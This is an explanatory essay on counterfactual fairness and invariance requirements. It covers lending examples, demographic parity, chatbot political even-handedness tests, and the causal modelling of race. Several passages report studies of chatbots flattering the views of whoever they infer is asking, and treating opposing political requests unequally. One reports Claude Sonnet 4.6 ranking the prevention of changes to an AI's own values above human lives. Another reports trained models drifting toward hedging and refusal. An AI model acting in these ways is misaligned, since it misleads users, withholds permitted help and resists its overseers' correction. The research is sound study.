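The comparison is an input swap because *C* is the same in both prompts. If a Black user who earns 42,000 dollars asks a chatbot about mortgages, the paired prompt comes from a white user who also earns 42,000 dollars. The test never uses the income of 52,000 dollars. The swap can be called a counterfactual about how the prompt might have been worded, whereas the definition of Kusner and colleagues concerns how the person's life might have gone. A chatbot that followed Rule 1 would pass this test, even though Rule 1 is the one that fails counterfactual fairness.

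### Ignoring race, and treating similar people similarly

Ignoring race, as Rule 1 does, does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. It is also unnecessary, since Rule 2 uses race and passes. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on variables that race does not affect, directly or indirectly, but they add that in many problems few if any recorded variables qualify.

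Another relative is the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment, which computer scientists call individual fairness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, made it exact. Take two people, *x* and *y*. A possibly random system *M* gives each of them a set of probabilities over outcomes, *M*(*x*) and *M*(*y*). Let *d*(*x*, *y*) measure how different the two people are for the task at hand, from 0 to 1, and let *D* measure how different their probabilities are. The requirement is that

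*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

If a lender either approves or denies, *D* can be the gap between two applicants' chances of approval. Applicants at a distance of 0.1 must have chances within 10 percentage points of each other. This rules out sharp cutoffs like Rule 1, which denies someone who earns $44,999 and approves an almost identical applicant who earns $45,000. A lender would have to raise the chance of approval gradually with income.

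Individual fairness compares two actual people, while counterfactual fairness compares one person with the same person under a different attribute. The two can agree or conflict, depending on the distance measure *d*. If *d* measures only the difference in income, two applicants who earn 42 are at distance zero and must have the same chance, which forbids Rule 2. If *d* measures the difference in *U*, those two applicants may be far apart, and an applicant who earns 42 with *A* = 1 is at distance zero from one who earns 52 with *A* = 0. Dwork and colleagues discuss adjusting the measure in this direction. They describe a rationale for affirmative action which holds that the usual measures miss potential left undeveloped by unequal access to resources, so the strongest members of one group should count as similar to the strongest members of the other.

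Somebody has to choose *d*. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to continual revision. Westen's objection applies here, since calling two applicants alike already takes a view about how to treat them. Counterfactual fairness replaces this judgment with a causal model, but only if we use the model. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) considers a 27-year-old man with a 60 percent chance of a loan, and asks whether a woman in his place would have the same chance. If we change the gender entry and ignore how gender is connected to the other entries, we can no longer distinguish counterfactual fairness from individual fairness.

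### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity requires that each group receive favorable decisions at the same rate. Suppose *U* is spread evenly between −20 and 20 in both groups. Rule 1 approves people with *A* = 0 when *U* is at least −5 (62.5 percent of them) and people with *A* = 1 only when *U* is at least 5 (37.5 percent of them). Rule 2 approves everyone whose *U* is at least −5, which is 62.5 percent of each group.

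But a lender could also reach parity by approving the best-paid 62.5 percent of one group and a random 62.5 percent of the other. Dwork and colleagues describe worse cases, such as an organization that deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority to justify discriminating against the group later. Parity allows all this because it restricts only group totals. Counterfactual fairness seems much stricter because it applies to each person.

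Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. They observed that researchers generally assume the background factors *U* are independent of the protected attribute, which means *U* has the same distribution in every group. If a decision depends only on *U*, every group must then receive favorable decisions at the same rate.

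For the converse, they take any system that satisfies parity and define its output to be the background variable. Their new system outputs the value of that variable. Nothing in the model affects a background variable, so changing someone's race cannot change the new system's output, and the system is counterfactually fair.

They also reanalyzed the law school data. Two simple methods, which give each student the same rank in the whole population as they have within their own group, had typical errors of 0.919 and 0.921. In their implementation, the method based on a knowledge variable had an error of 0.936. The remainder method had a lower error, 0.908, but its predictions differed systematically between groups. If the more elaborate methods achieve no more than ranking does, building a causal model seems to be wasted effort.

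Silva accepts the first implication only in a special case. The implication can fail if the system uses other facts correlated with race, such as circumstances that come before race in the causal order. It also may not hold for path-specific fairness, which forbids only the effects of race along causal paths judged illegitimate. He rejects the converse outright because he thinks the proof wrongly treats a mathematical construct as a real cause. Calling a number a "background variable", in his view, does not make it a feature of the applicant that would have stayed the same if the applicant's race had been different.

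His counterexample also applies to the lender. The equation for income assumes that each person has a single *U*, which would be the same under either race. If each person instead has two, *U*₀ and *U*₁, both spread evenly between −20 and 20, income is 50 + *U*₀ when *A* = 0 and 40 + *U*₁ when *A* = 1. An applicant with *A* = 1 and *U*₁ = 2 earns 42, as before, and Rule 2 approves the loan. But if the same applicant's *U*₀ is −8, their income would also be 42 if *A* had been 0, and Rule 2 would have denied the loan. Rule 2 still approves 62.5 percent of each group, so it satisfies parity but is not counterfactually fair.

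We can't tell from data whether people have one *U* or two, because nobody earns an income under both races. Silva shows that even a perfect experiment would leave the correlation between a person's two possible incomes unknown. If we assume that the two incomes always move together, parity implies counterfactual fairness for some kinds of rule. He describes this result as strong causal assumptions in disguise.

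Rosenblatt and Witter partly anticipated this. They acknowledge earlier work showing that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once the causal model is specified, and say that their own result applies when they can build any model they like. That seems to decide the matter in Silva's favor, because a causal model is a claim about how an applicant's life would have gone, and a lender under investigation cannot be free to choose the model that clears it. Their criticism of the practice holds up better. Anyone who uses these methods has to guess at a model, and the guess may add little to a simple ranking within groups.

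Their first implication can also be used as a test, because a lender with unequal approval rates is not counterfactually fair where its assumptions hold. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a version of this for a well-known case from the 1970s. The University of California, Berkeley admitted a smaller share of women than men, largely because women tended to apply to more competitive departments. A counterfactually fair admissions process would have to remove the whole gap, including the part due to applicants' choice of department. Many people would find that excessive. Kusner and colleagues were willing to accept this part of the gap if the choice was the applicant's own.

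Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) find a narrower link between the two ideas in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*. They model students whose coursework depends on gender, ability and chance events such as a distracting neighbor. They assume ability can be worked out from the observed record, and draw the chance events afresh in each counterfactual. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity at every level of ability. This is stricter than overall parity, which a system could satisfy by favoring boys among the strongest students and girls among the weakest. They agree with Silva that overall parity is generally not enough for counterfactual fairness.

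### What invariance implies about the data

Nobody observes the counterfactual version of an application or a review, so the definitions can't be checked directly. Veitch and colleagues found that the conditions a counterfactually invariant predictor must meet in observed data depend on whether the input causes the outcome or the outcome causes the input.

Suppose a program reads product reviews and predicts how many readers will vote them helpful. The text causes the votes. The irrelevant attribute *Z* is whether the review is positive, and some outside factor is related to both *Z* and the votes. For example, book reviews may be more positive than others, and book buyers may also vote more often. An invariant predictor uses only the part of the text that *Z* does not affect, and in this setting that part is unrelated to *Z*. Its predictions must therefore be statistically independent of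 *Z*, written *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*, which means they have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews. When *Z* is a protected attribute, this condition is called demographic parity.

With film reviews, the causal direction is reversed. A reviewer's opinion of the film, recorded as a star rating *Y*, causes the text. Let *Z* be the genre, and suppose that fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings to films in general than fans of horror do. Even the part of the text that genre does not affect will then be more favorable for romantic comedies, because it reflects the rating. A good invariant predictor will therefore rightly give romantic comedies higher scores on average. Invariance requires that, among reviews with the same true rating, the predictions have the same distribution for each genre, written *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*. Fairness researchers call this condition equalized odds.

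In the theorem's remaining case, the text causes the outcome, but *Z* and *Y* are related because of how the data were selected. For example, the data set might leave out most unhelpful reviews of one kind. Invariance again implies equalized odds, provided there is no outside common cause and the association between *Z* and *Y* is "purely spurious". This means that, once *Z* is known, the part of the input that *Z* does not affect contains all the information the input has about *Y*.

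Developers who want an invariant predictor can penalize it during training for violating the matching condition. They have to get the causal direction right, since the two conditions are generally incompatible. Enforcing demographic parity on the film reviews would make the program discard information about what reviewers thought.

Anthis and Veitch strengthened the theorem from an implication to an equivalence. They assume that the association is purely spurious and that no causal effects cancel exactly. Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a familiar group criterion, and the kind of distortion in the data determines which one. Calibration, the last criterion in the table, requires that among people who receive the same prediction, the outcome be equally common in each group.

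| Distortion in the data | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in recording the outcome | Race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits one | Demographic parity |
| Selection by outcome | People with a disease, and people of higher social status, are likelier to have the lab tests that put them in the data | Equalized odds |
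| Selection by inputs | A bank has records only of its own customers, and both finances and group membership affected who became one | Calibration |

In the experiment with artificial distortions, the counterfactually fair predictor violated the matching criterion by at most 0.004 in each case, and the others by between 0.08 and 0.82. The three criteria conflict, and people in the field have long had little basis for choosing among them. This result helps them choose, but the choice now depends on knowing what went wrong with the data.

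### Why passing the check does not prove invariance

The right statistical check can show that a predictor is not invariant, but it cannot show that one is. Veitch and colleagues call this a fundamental restriction of using observational data. The check tests only distributions, whereas invariance must hold in each case. The data may also lack some values of *Z*, or the model may omit a common cause of *Z* and the input.

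Fawkes and Evans show how large the gap can be with an example that uses only two binary variables. Suppose a lender approves half the applicants of each race, so that approval is independent of race. There are four kinds of applicant: those the lender would approve whatever their race, those it would deny whatever their race, those it would approve only if *A* = 0, and those it would approve only if *A* = 1. If half the applicants are of the first kind and half of the second, the lender is invariant. If half are of the third kind and half of the fourth, changing any applicant's race would have changed the decision. Both lenders produce identical records, as do infinitely many mixtures of the two, but only the first lender is invariant.

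Anthis and Veitch's equivalence proof assumes that effects do not cancel exactly across the population, which excludes cases like the second lender's. Researchers often defend this assumption by saying that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. That might be true in nature, but a developer who trains a system until the approval rates match could produce exact cancellation unintentionally.

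People who build these systems often settle for the check anyway. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study programs that search clinical notes for signs of substance abuse. A program may learn to recognize which hospital wrote a note and rely on how common substance abuse was there, then make errors when that hospital changes which patients it includes. The researchers want predictions that are invariant to the hospital. Counterfactual notes are often unobservable, so they enforce equalized odds, which they describe as a necessary condition. This partial guarantee may be enough for their purpose, which is accuracy when conditions change. But an applicant who was denied a loan wants to know about one decision, which the check does not assess.

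A further result from Fawkes and Evans suggests that Rule 2 is unusual. They prove that in almost all causal models where every variable takes a limited number of values, a rule is counterfactually invariant only if it depends solely on variables that the attribute does not affect. If race affects everything on the application, the only invariant rules in these models are constant ones, such as approving everybody. Rule 2 is still invariant because its equation for income is exactly additive, with a single *U* that the lender can recover by subtraction. Fawkes and Evans suggest that models which permit useful invariant rules may in some cases be "special exceptions".

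## Which values can be written as invariances

Counterfactual invariance can concern any feature of a situation, not only race or sex, so it might express values other than nondiscrimination. At least four seem to have this form.

| Value | What changes | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Political even-handedness | The side a user wants help with | The quality of the help |
| Resistance to flattery | The opinion a user states | The system's own answer |
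| Integrity | Whether anyone is watching | The system's conduct |
| Equal regard for lives | The nationality of the people at risk | The weight on each life |

### Helping both political sides

A chatbot that writes a strong essay for one party's health policy should write an equally strong one for the other party's. Because the essays should reach opposite conclusions, this requirement covers only what Demir and colleagues call the task-relevant behavior, which here includes depth and willingness to help.

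Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes requests from opposing perspectives, in tasks that range from persuasive essays to jokes. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Sonnet 4.5 itself, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic measured refusals separately, and Llama 4 had the highest rate, 9 percent.

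To check the grader, Anthropic had other models repeat some of the grading. GPT-5's even-handedness ratings matched Sonnet 4.5's 92 percent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. But graders can agree and still miss problems, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful but did not engage with the request.

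OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. OpenAI's standard is that objectivity "should be invariant to prompt slant", but its grader scores each reply separately, from 0 to 1, for faults such as voicing personal opinions, covering only one side or amplifying the user's language. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

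Newer models do much worse on a stricter test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired 50 sets of topics that play similar roles on opposite sides, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A judge model compared the two replies in each pair for 38 techniques of slanted writing. GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm when asked to criticize Christianity. When asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered criticism of particular laws and movements instead. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0 percent for consistent rhetoric and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5 percent. The same two models scored 90 and 91 percent on Anthropic's set of paired requests.

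The gap comes largely from what the graders compared. Anthropic had warned that the more dimensions a test includes, the less likely any model is to pass. Almost every model would fail a test that required the word "although" to appear at the same point in both replies, while a test that compared only length would miss slanted wording.

Most of this work concerns American politics, which has two main sides to swap. *Polistemics* (2026) examines how chatbots pass on information about German and Dutch parties. At baseline, scores for German parties ranged from 94 to 99 percent. The differences grew when the information was imperfect. The average gap between the best- and worst-scoring parties was 4.7 percentage points for a GPT model, 8.3 for Claude and 11.9 for Qwen. *Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps countries in legally equivalent disputes. Two Qwen3.5 models rejected the scenario's premise for only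 one of the two countries in 22.3 and 14.2 percent of pairs. The other models did so in at most 2.8 percent.

Even-handedness is hardest to apply when the evidence favors one side. Suppose one user asks for research supporting a claim that most studies contradict, and another asks for research against it. An accurate chatbot will have more to cite for the second user. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate, but its grader also checks whether the evidence in both replies is similarly strong, and honest replies can't meet that standard when the evidence is lopsided. A tester could leave such topics out or compare effort instead of evidence. Either way, the tester must judge which disputes are open, because swapping the sides can't determine that.

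### Agreeing with whoever asks

Chatbots tend to agree with the people they talk to, which researchers call sycophancy. Avoiding sycophancy is easy to state as an invariance requirement. If someone asks whether a business plan is sound, the chatbot's verdict should be the same whether they call the plan brilliant or hopeless.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) measures how six models' political answers change with information about the person asking. When the models were told that the asker was a conservative Republican, their answers moved right by 0.060 to 0.092 on the paper's scale. When they were told that the asker was a progressive, their answers moved left by only 0.003 to 0.017. The models whose initial answers were furthest left also tended to move furthest right for the Republican (a correlation of 0.80), which would be odd if their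 left-leaning answers reflected stable political views.

The paper's explanation is that models infer who is asking even when nobody tells them. If a model already assumes the user is left-leaning, being told that the user is progressive changes its answers little. The limits of the scale may account for part of the pattern, since a model that starts far to the left has more room to move right than left. But if the paper's explanation is even partly correct, leaving the user's opinion out of a prompt does not give political audits a neutral baseline, because they would still partly measure how models tailor their answers to the views they assume auditors hold.

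This requirement is difficult to apply because people's opinions often come with reasons. A nurse might write, "I think this dose is too high, because the patient weighs only 40 kilograms." A chatbot that gave the same answer with and without that sentence would be ignoring evidence. The tester therefore has to keep the patient's weight in both prompts and vary only whether the nurse approves of the dose. The chatbot's verdict on the dose should then stay the same, but its explanation may differ, since a nurse who is mistaken needs to hear why.

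### Conduct when nobody is watching

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon's challenge is that anyone with such a ring would do the same. A person of integrity would prove him wrong by acting the same way with the ring as without it. Similarly, under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should behave consistently whether or not anyone is testing or observing it.

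Sometimes, though, an observer should change how the system behaves. If a user asks an assistant to read out her medical results and then mentions that a colleague has walked in, a discreet assistant will stop and ask whether to continue. The requirement therefore has to be limited to observers whose only role is to check the system's conduct, because their presence, unlike the colleague's, gives the system no new reason to act differently.

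This requirement also covers only part of what people mean by integrity, which includes both good conduct and consistent conduct. The invariance requires only consistency. An official who takes bribes whether or not anyone is watching satisfies it, but people would not say he has integrity.

### The weight of a life

Someone who regards all lives as equal gives a life the same weight whatever the person's nationality. In the widely discussed paper *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported that language models give lives different weights depending on nationality. They gave models pairs of outcomes, asked which "implied state of the world" the models would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions.

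From these choices they estimated a utility for every outcome, meaning a number that is higher the more a model prefers it. Because models do not always choose the same way, each outcome *o* has a bell curve of utilities with mean μ(*o*) and variance σ²(*o*). The probability that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ converts the gap between the means into a probability, which is one half when the means are equal. For each country they then fitted a curve to the utility of *N* lives,

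*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

and calculated how many lives from one country would have the same utility as a given number from another. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A ratio that large need not reflect a strong preference between nationalities. Suppose the curves for two countries have the same slope *a* but differ in *b* by 0.46. The exchange rate is *e* raised to the power 0.46/*a*. If *a* is 1, about 1.6 lives from one country equal one from the other. If *a* is 0.2, about ten do, because the model responds only weakly to the number of people saved, so the calculation turns a small difference between countries into a large number of lives. The wording adds another uncertainty, because preferring one state of the world to another may not amount to deciding to let one group die.

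Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the format had produced the result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favored some countries. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison. They averaged the ratings instead of calculating exchange rates, so this was not an exact repeat of the original analysis. Neutral answers are also common on other moral questions. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers 24 models, neutral answers made up between 48.2 and 100 percent of stated preferences when the format allowed them.

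Khan and colleagues' result weakens the original claim without refuting it. GPT-4o did not split evenly between the countries once the order of the options was reversed, as a chooser with no leaning would have. Training may also have taught the model to reply "no preference". Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly. Still, a leaning that appears only when the model has to pick one side is much weaker than a willingness to sacrifice ten people for one.

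Later work shows that the weights also depend on the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models in five settings: with no stated task, or while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed across settings, but the exchange rates between outcomes did. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest, and the typical difference between two settings was 1.55 times. When working on a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions, compared with none when it had no stated task.

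Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such rankings motivate models. They first confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes consistently, including lives saved by nationality, religion and species. They then asked for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect differences in quality. In a separate comparison, with the funded outcome held fixed, they preferred work done after a direct appeal for effort to work done without one 76.8 percent of the time.

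This counts against the idea that the rankings are goals that models pursue. It is weaker evidence about equal regard, because a doctor can work equally hard for every patient and still put some nationalities first when beds run short. A more direct test would ask a model to plan the same evacuation twice, with the nationalities swapped.

A planner who passed that test would still have to decide how to distribute benefits. Suppose a full course of a drug would give one patient 30 more years of life, while splitting it between two patients would give each of them one more year. Both choices are compatible with ignoring nationality. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) reports that 11 models consistently favored justice, in the sense of equal distribution, over benefit to the patient. Equal regard for lives doesn't determine whether that preference is right. It also leaves open whether nationality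 may matter indirectly, through life expectancy. A planner who counts years of life would put saving a child in Japan ahead of saving one in Nigeria, because people in Japan live decades longer on average.

### Values that ask for a particular response

We can test whether an invariance requirement could express a value by swapping outputs. If a system satisfies the requirement, it will still satisfy it after we swap two of its outputs everywhere, so that it gives B where it gave A and A where it gave B, because any two outputs that were the same are still the same. If one version of the system fits the value better than the other, an invariance requirement cannot fully express that value.

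A chatbot that writes excellent essays for both parties is as even-handed as one that writes terrible essays for both, so exchanging the excellent essays for terrible ones preserves even-handedness. The same kind of exchange does not always preserve kindness. If a chatbot comforts everyone who is grieving and we replace its comforting replies with mocking ones, it becomes cruel while staying just as consistent.

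Mercy can't be written as an invariance either. A judge who always gives less than the deserved sentence and a judge who always gives the full sentence may both ignore everything irrelevant about the defendant, but only the first is merciful. Nor can helpfulness, because a chatbot can satisfy an invariance by being equally useless to everyone.

Gratitude requires treating people differently according to what they have done for us. Someone who thanked strangers as warmly as the friend who had nursed them through an illness would be missing the point. Yet gratitude also includes an invariance, since the thanks should not depend on whether the friend is rich. Kindness likewise should not depend on whether its recipient can return the favor. These values combine a view about what should make no difference with a view about what to do, and a specification that contained only the first would omit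 most of what people admire in them.

### Eight rules that comply

The same limitation applies to every value in the table, and counting the possible rules makes it precise. Without any restriction, a system that decides 12 cases with two possible outputs for each could follow any of 2¹² = 4,096 rules. If an invariance requirement sorts the cases into three classes of four and requires the same output for every case in a class, only 2³ = 8 rules remain. In general, *k* classes and *m* outputs leave *m*ᵏ rules.

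The requirement has eliminated 99.8 percent of the possible rules, but it does not determine which of the remaining eight is best. One of the eight refuses everyone if the outputs are "help" and "refuse", and one harms everyone if the outputs are "help" and "harm". The requirement groups cases into classes without specifying what each class should get. This objection applies even if everyone agrees on the classes, whereas Westen's charge that equality is empty was about where the classes come from.

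Requiring identical outputs can also group together cases that nobody meant to treat alike. It seems reasonable that one day's difference in age should not affect whether a system lets someone sign a contract. But if the output must be the same for any two people born a day apart, then it must be the same for people born two days apart, and so on, until it must be the same for a five-year-old and a 50-year-old. Requirements such as the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues avoid this by allowing small differences in output between similar cases, which can add up to large differences between dissimilar ones.

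### Properties of pairs of runs

The same structure appears in computer security. A trace is a record of one run of a program. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes trace properties, which an inspector can check one run at a time, from hyperproperties, which concern several runs together. Secure information flow is a hyperproperty. It can require, for instance, that changing a secret file make no difference to what an outsider sees. An inspector can check this only by comparing runs with different secrets.

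*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) applies the distinction to lending. Checking that a person with no income does not get a loan requires looking at only one decision at a time, but checking that a rejected applicant would still be rejected with a lower income requires comparing two decisions. *CertiFair* (2022) makes the same point about individual fairness and describes how to verify it with ordinary tools. The verifier joins two copies of a neural network into one larger network, feeds each copy one member of a pair, and checks the larger network as a single system.

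In practice, a user can rarely detect a violation. Someone who reads GPT-5.5's careful reply about Islam may find nothing wrong with it until they compare it with the reply about Christianity. Even a careful review of thousands of separate conversations could miss the problem. OpenAI can score replies one at a time because it first wrote reference replies to illustrate its standard of objectivity. These show what a good reply contains, which an invariance requirement does not specify.

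Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* explains that narrowing the range of things a program may do always preserves its trace properties, but not always its hyperproperties. Suppose a chatbot may answer either "yes" or "no" to a question, and gives each answer with the same probability to users of both parties. If a developer then blocks "no" for one party's users, every reply is still one that the original rules allowed, but the two groups no longer get the same treatment.

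### Adding a goal

Supporters of invariance requirements can accept the counting argument and reply that nobody proposes using such requirements without another goal. That goal determines which of the eight rules is best. The invariance is still useful because it reduces the number of yes-or-no decisions someone has to get right from 12 to three.

Phan and colleagues' work supports this reply. Besides consistent rhetoric, they report a score called Helpfulness Consistency. A judge rates how helpful each response is, and the score is the average rating, with no comparison between sides. Despite its name, the score therefore measures a goal rather than an invariance. They needed it because a model that hedges every political answer can score well on consistent rhetoric. When they trained a model for balanced rhetoric alone, it drifted toward hedging and refusal. When they trained for helpfulness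 alone, it adopted whatever stance the prompt invited. Training for both raised both scores.

Improving one of the two measures can worsen the other. Phan and colleagues also tried Anthropic's published instructions for even-handedness on Claude models. Consistency of rhetoric rose, but helpfulness fell by about as much, so the average of the two scores hardly changed. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much helpfulness a developer should give up for balance, which the invariance requirement does not determine.

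An invariance constraint also cannot correct a bad goal whose effects are the same in every case it compares. If developers train a chatbot to win users' approval, it may praise a Democrat's weak essay and a Republican's weak essay equally, passing a test of even-handedness while misleading both writers. A separate requirement about flattery might catch the problem, but only if the praise changes with the view a user states. A chatbot that praised every essay, even those their writers called bad, would pass that test too.

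So the reply is correct, but it is more convincing for some values than for others. People who disagree about abortion can still agree that a chatbot should help both sides equally well, and that constraint covers much of what they want from it on the subject. But requiring a chatbot to treat all bereaved people the same does little to ensure that it is kind to them.

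## Can a person's race be changed while all else stays the same?

An invariance requirement has to specify a change, and the lending examples so far have assumed that the change is possible. In the worked example, an analyst switched an applicant's race, recalculated their income and kept their talent and luck the same. Some philosophers and legal scholars think this misdescribes race. On their view, an applicant's schooling, neighborhood and income are part of what it is to belong to a race in a society like the United States, not merely results of it. If so, the phrase "had the applicant's race been different" does not yet specify a definite comparison.

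### Holland's older objection

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that an attribute such as race cannot be a cause in an experiment. A doctor can give a patient either a drug or a placebo, but nobody can assign a person's race. In Holland's view, a person whose race changed would no longer be the same unit of study, so claims about the effects of race describe only associations within a population.

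Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, treats this as a practical difficulty that researchers can work around. They can show a decision-maker two candidates who have identical credentials but differ in something that indicates race, such as the name on a résumé. The comedian Eddie Murphy illustrated the method in a 1984 television sketch, in which he wore white makeup to see how people in New York would treat him as a white man.

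Practical limits on experiments are not decisive. Ethics boards forbid experiments that make people smoke, for example, but Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that it is clear what such an experiment would look like. He thinks what matters is whether a variable could change independently of a person's other properties.

Even when a change of race is possible in principle, it can be the wrong change to consider. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagined altering a fetus's genes so that the future child would have a different race. Weinberger objects that this would not help a candidate who was turned down for a job last week, because the candidate is not asking whether she would have got the job after living her whole life as a member of another race. In that life she might never have applied. Counterfactual fairness,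 as Kusner and colleagues define it, comes close to testing what would have happened in that other life, because it recalculates everything about the applicant that race affects.

Kohler-Hausmann's own objection would stand even if every experiment were possible. She thinks the experiments rest on a mistake about what race is.

### The modularity argument

Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu developed this objection into an argument against causal models of discrimination in general. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) reject its conclusion, but in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* they set out the argument roughly as follows.

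1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if she receives worse treatment than others and her race causes it.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if it is modular, meaning that an analyst can change it without changing the model's other variables, except through its effects.
3. Race is socially constructed. It partly consists of the features that these models list as its effects, so it is not modular.
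4. Causal models therefore cannot represent racial discrimination.

The causal view of discrimination in the opening premise is common in American law, social science and machine learning. In one standard formulation, the test is whether an employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, reports the objection that this wording treats race as skin type alone.

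Modularity matters because causal models get their results by changing one part of a system at a time. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, the main example is the Berkeley admissions case. Let *S* be an applicant's sex, *D* the department and *A* the admission decision. The usual model has two equations:

*D* = *f*(*S*) and *A* = *g*(*S*, *D*).

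To find the direct effect of sex in the mathematics department, an analyst sets *D* to mathematics for everyone and compares *g*(male, mathematics) with *g*(female, mathematics). This makes sense only if fixing the department doesn't change *g*. But if men's and women's different choices of department are part of what sex means to an admissions committee, then the committee would respond differently to sex in a world where everyone applies to mathematics, so *g* would change.

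### The Catholic example

The argument relies on a distinction between causes and constituents. In a causal relation, one thing brings about another over time, as when a rock breaks a window. In a constitutive relation, some features make a thing what it is. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, bonded in the right way, are a water molecule rather than the cause of one that appears later. Removing one hydrogen atom leaves a different molecule with different properties, not a water molecule with one feature changed.

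Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the distinction with religion. Suppose a causal model has one variable for being Catholic, and others for accepting papal infallibility, attending Sunday Mass and believing in the resurrection of Christ. All of them may affect an outcome such as a hiring decision. They argue that the model should not have arrows from "Catholic" to the beliefs and practices, or the other way, because nobody can say what Catholicism is apart from such beliefs and practices.

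They imagine an intervention that replaces Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple for every Catholic. They think this would produce a different religion, so the implications of a modular model are plainly wrong. In such a model, "Catholic" would keep its present meaning and all its other effects, and an analyst could even delete the link to the resurrection and still draw the same conclusions about Catholics.

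Many Catholics skip Mass, and a researcher could easily tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but rejects papal infallibility. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept this, but their claim is about the category. They argue that the Pope remains "a Catholic-y thing" even if a particular Catholic wants nothing to do with him, so the researcher has not isolated the effect of Catholicism from the effect of the Pope. They do not insist that papal infallibility is a constituent of Catholicism, only that if it is one, it is not modular.

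Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same reasoning to sex. In our society people associate mathematics with men, and more men than women apply to study it. A model can predict how women would fare if both sexes applied at equal rates, but sex would have a different social meaning in that world. They doubt that the prediction would help anyone decide whether a department discriminates in the actual world.

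The argument is more convincing about large changes than about single decisions. Abolishing Mass would change what Catholicism is, but telling one employer that one candidate skips Mass would not. A lender's critics usually ask about particular decisions, made while the social categories stay as they are.

A version of this worry also applies to single decisions. Kohler-Hausmann argues that if the signs of race shape how people interpret everything else about a candidate, two candidates of different races with the "same" credentials differ in more than race. An employer may read the same degree, job history or joke differently depending on the candidate's race.

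### Thick and thin constructionism

Most participants in this debate accept that race is socially constructed, meaning that the divisions between races come from society rather than biology. Kohler-Hausmann traces American racial categories to practices such as slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregated housing, which turned some physical differences into markers of status. People who accept this history can still disagree about what a person's race consists of now.

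Thin constructionists hold that race consists only of appearance and ancestry, although society made those features matter. Thick constructionists add social facts about the person. Mossé and colleagues give several examples. The philosopher Paul Taylor includes a person's position in social conditions such as employment, insurance and housing. The legal scholar Ian Haney-López describes race as a combination of chance (looks and ancestry), context (the social setting) and choice (everyday decisions). Charles Mills listed seven criteria for race, including culture, experience and how people identify themselves.

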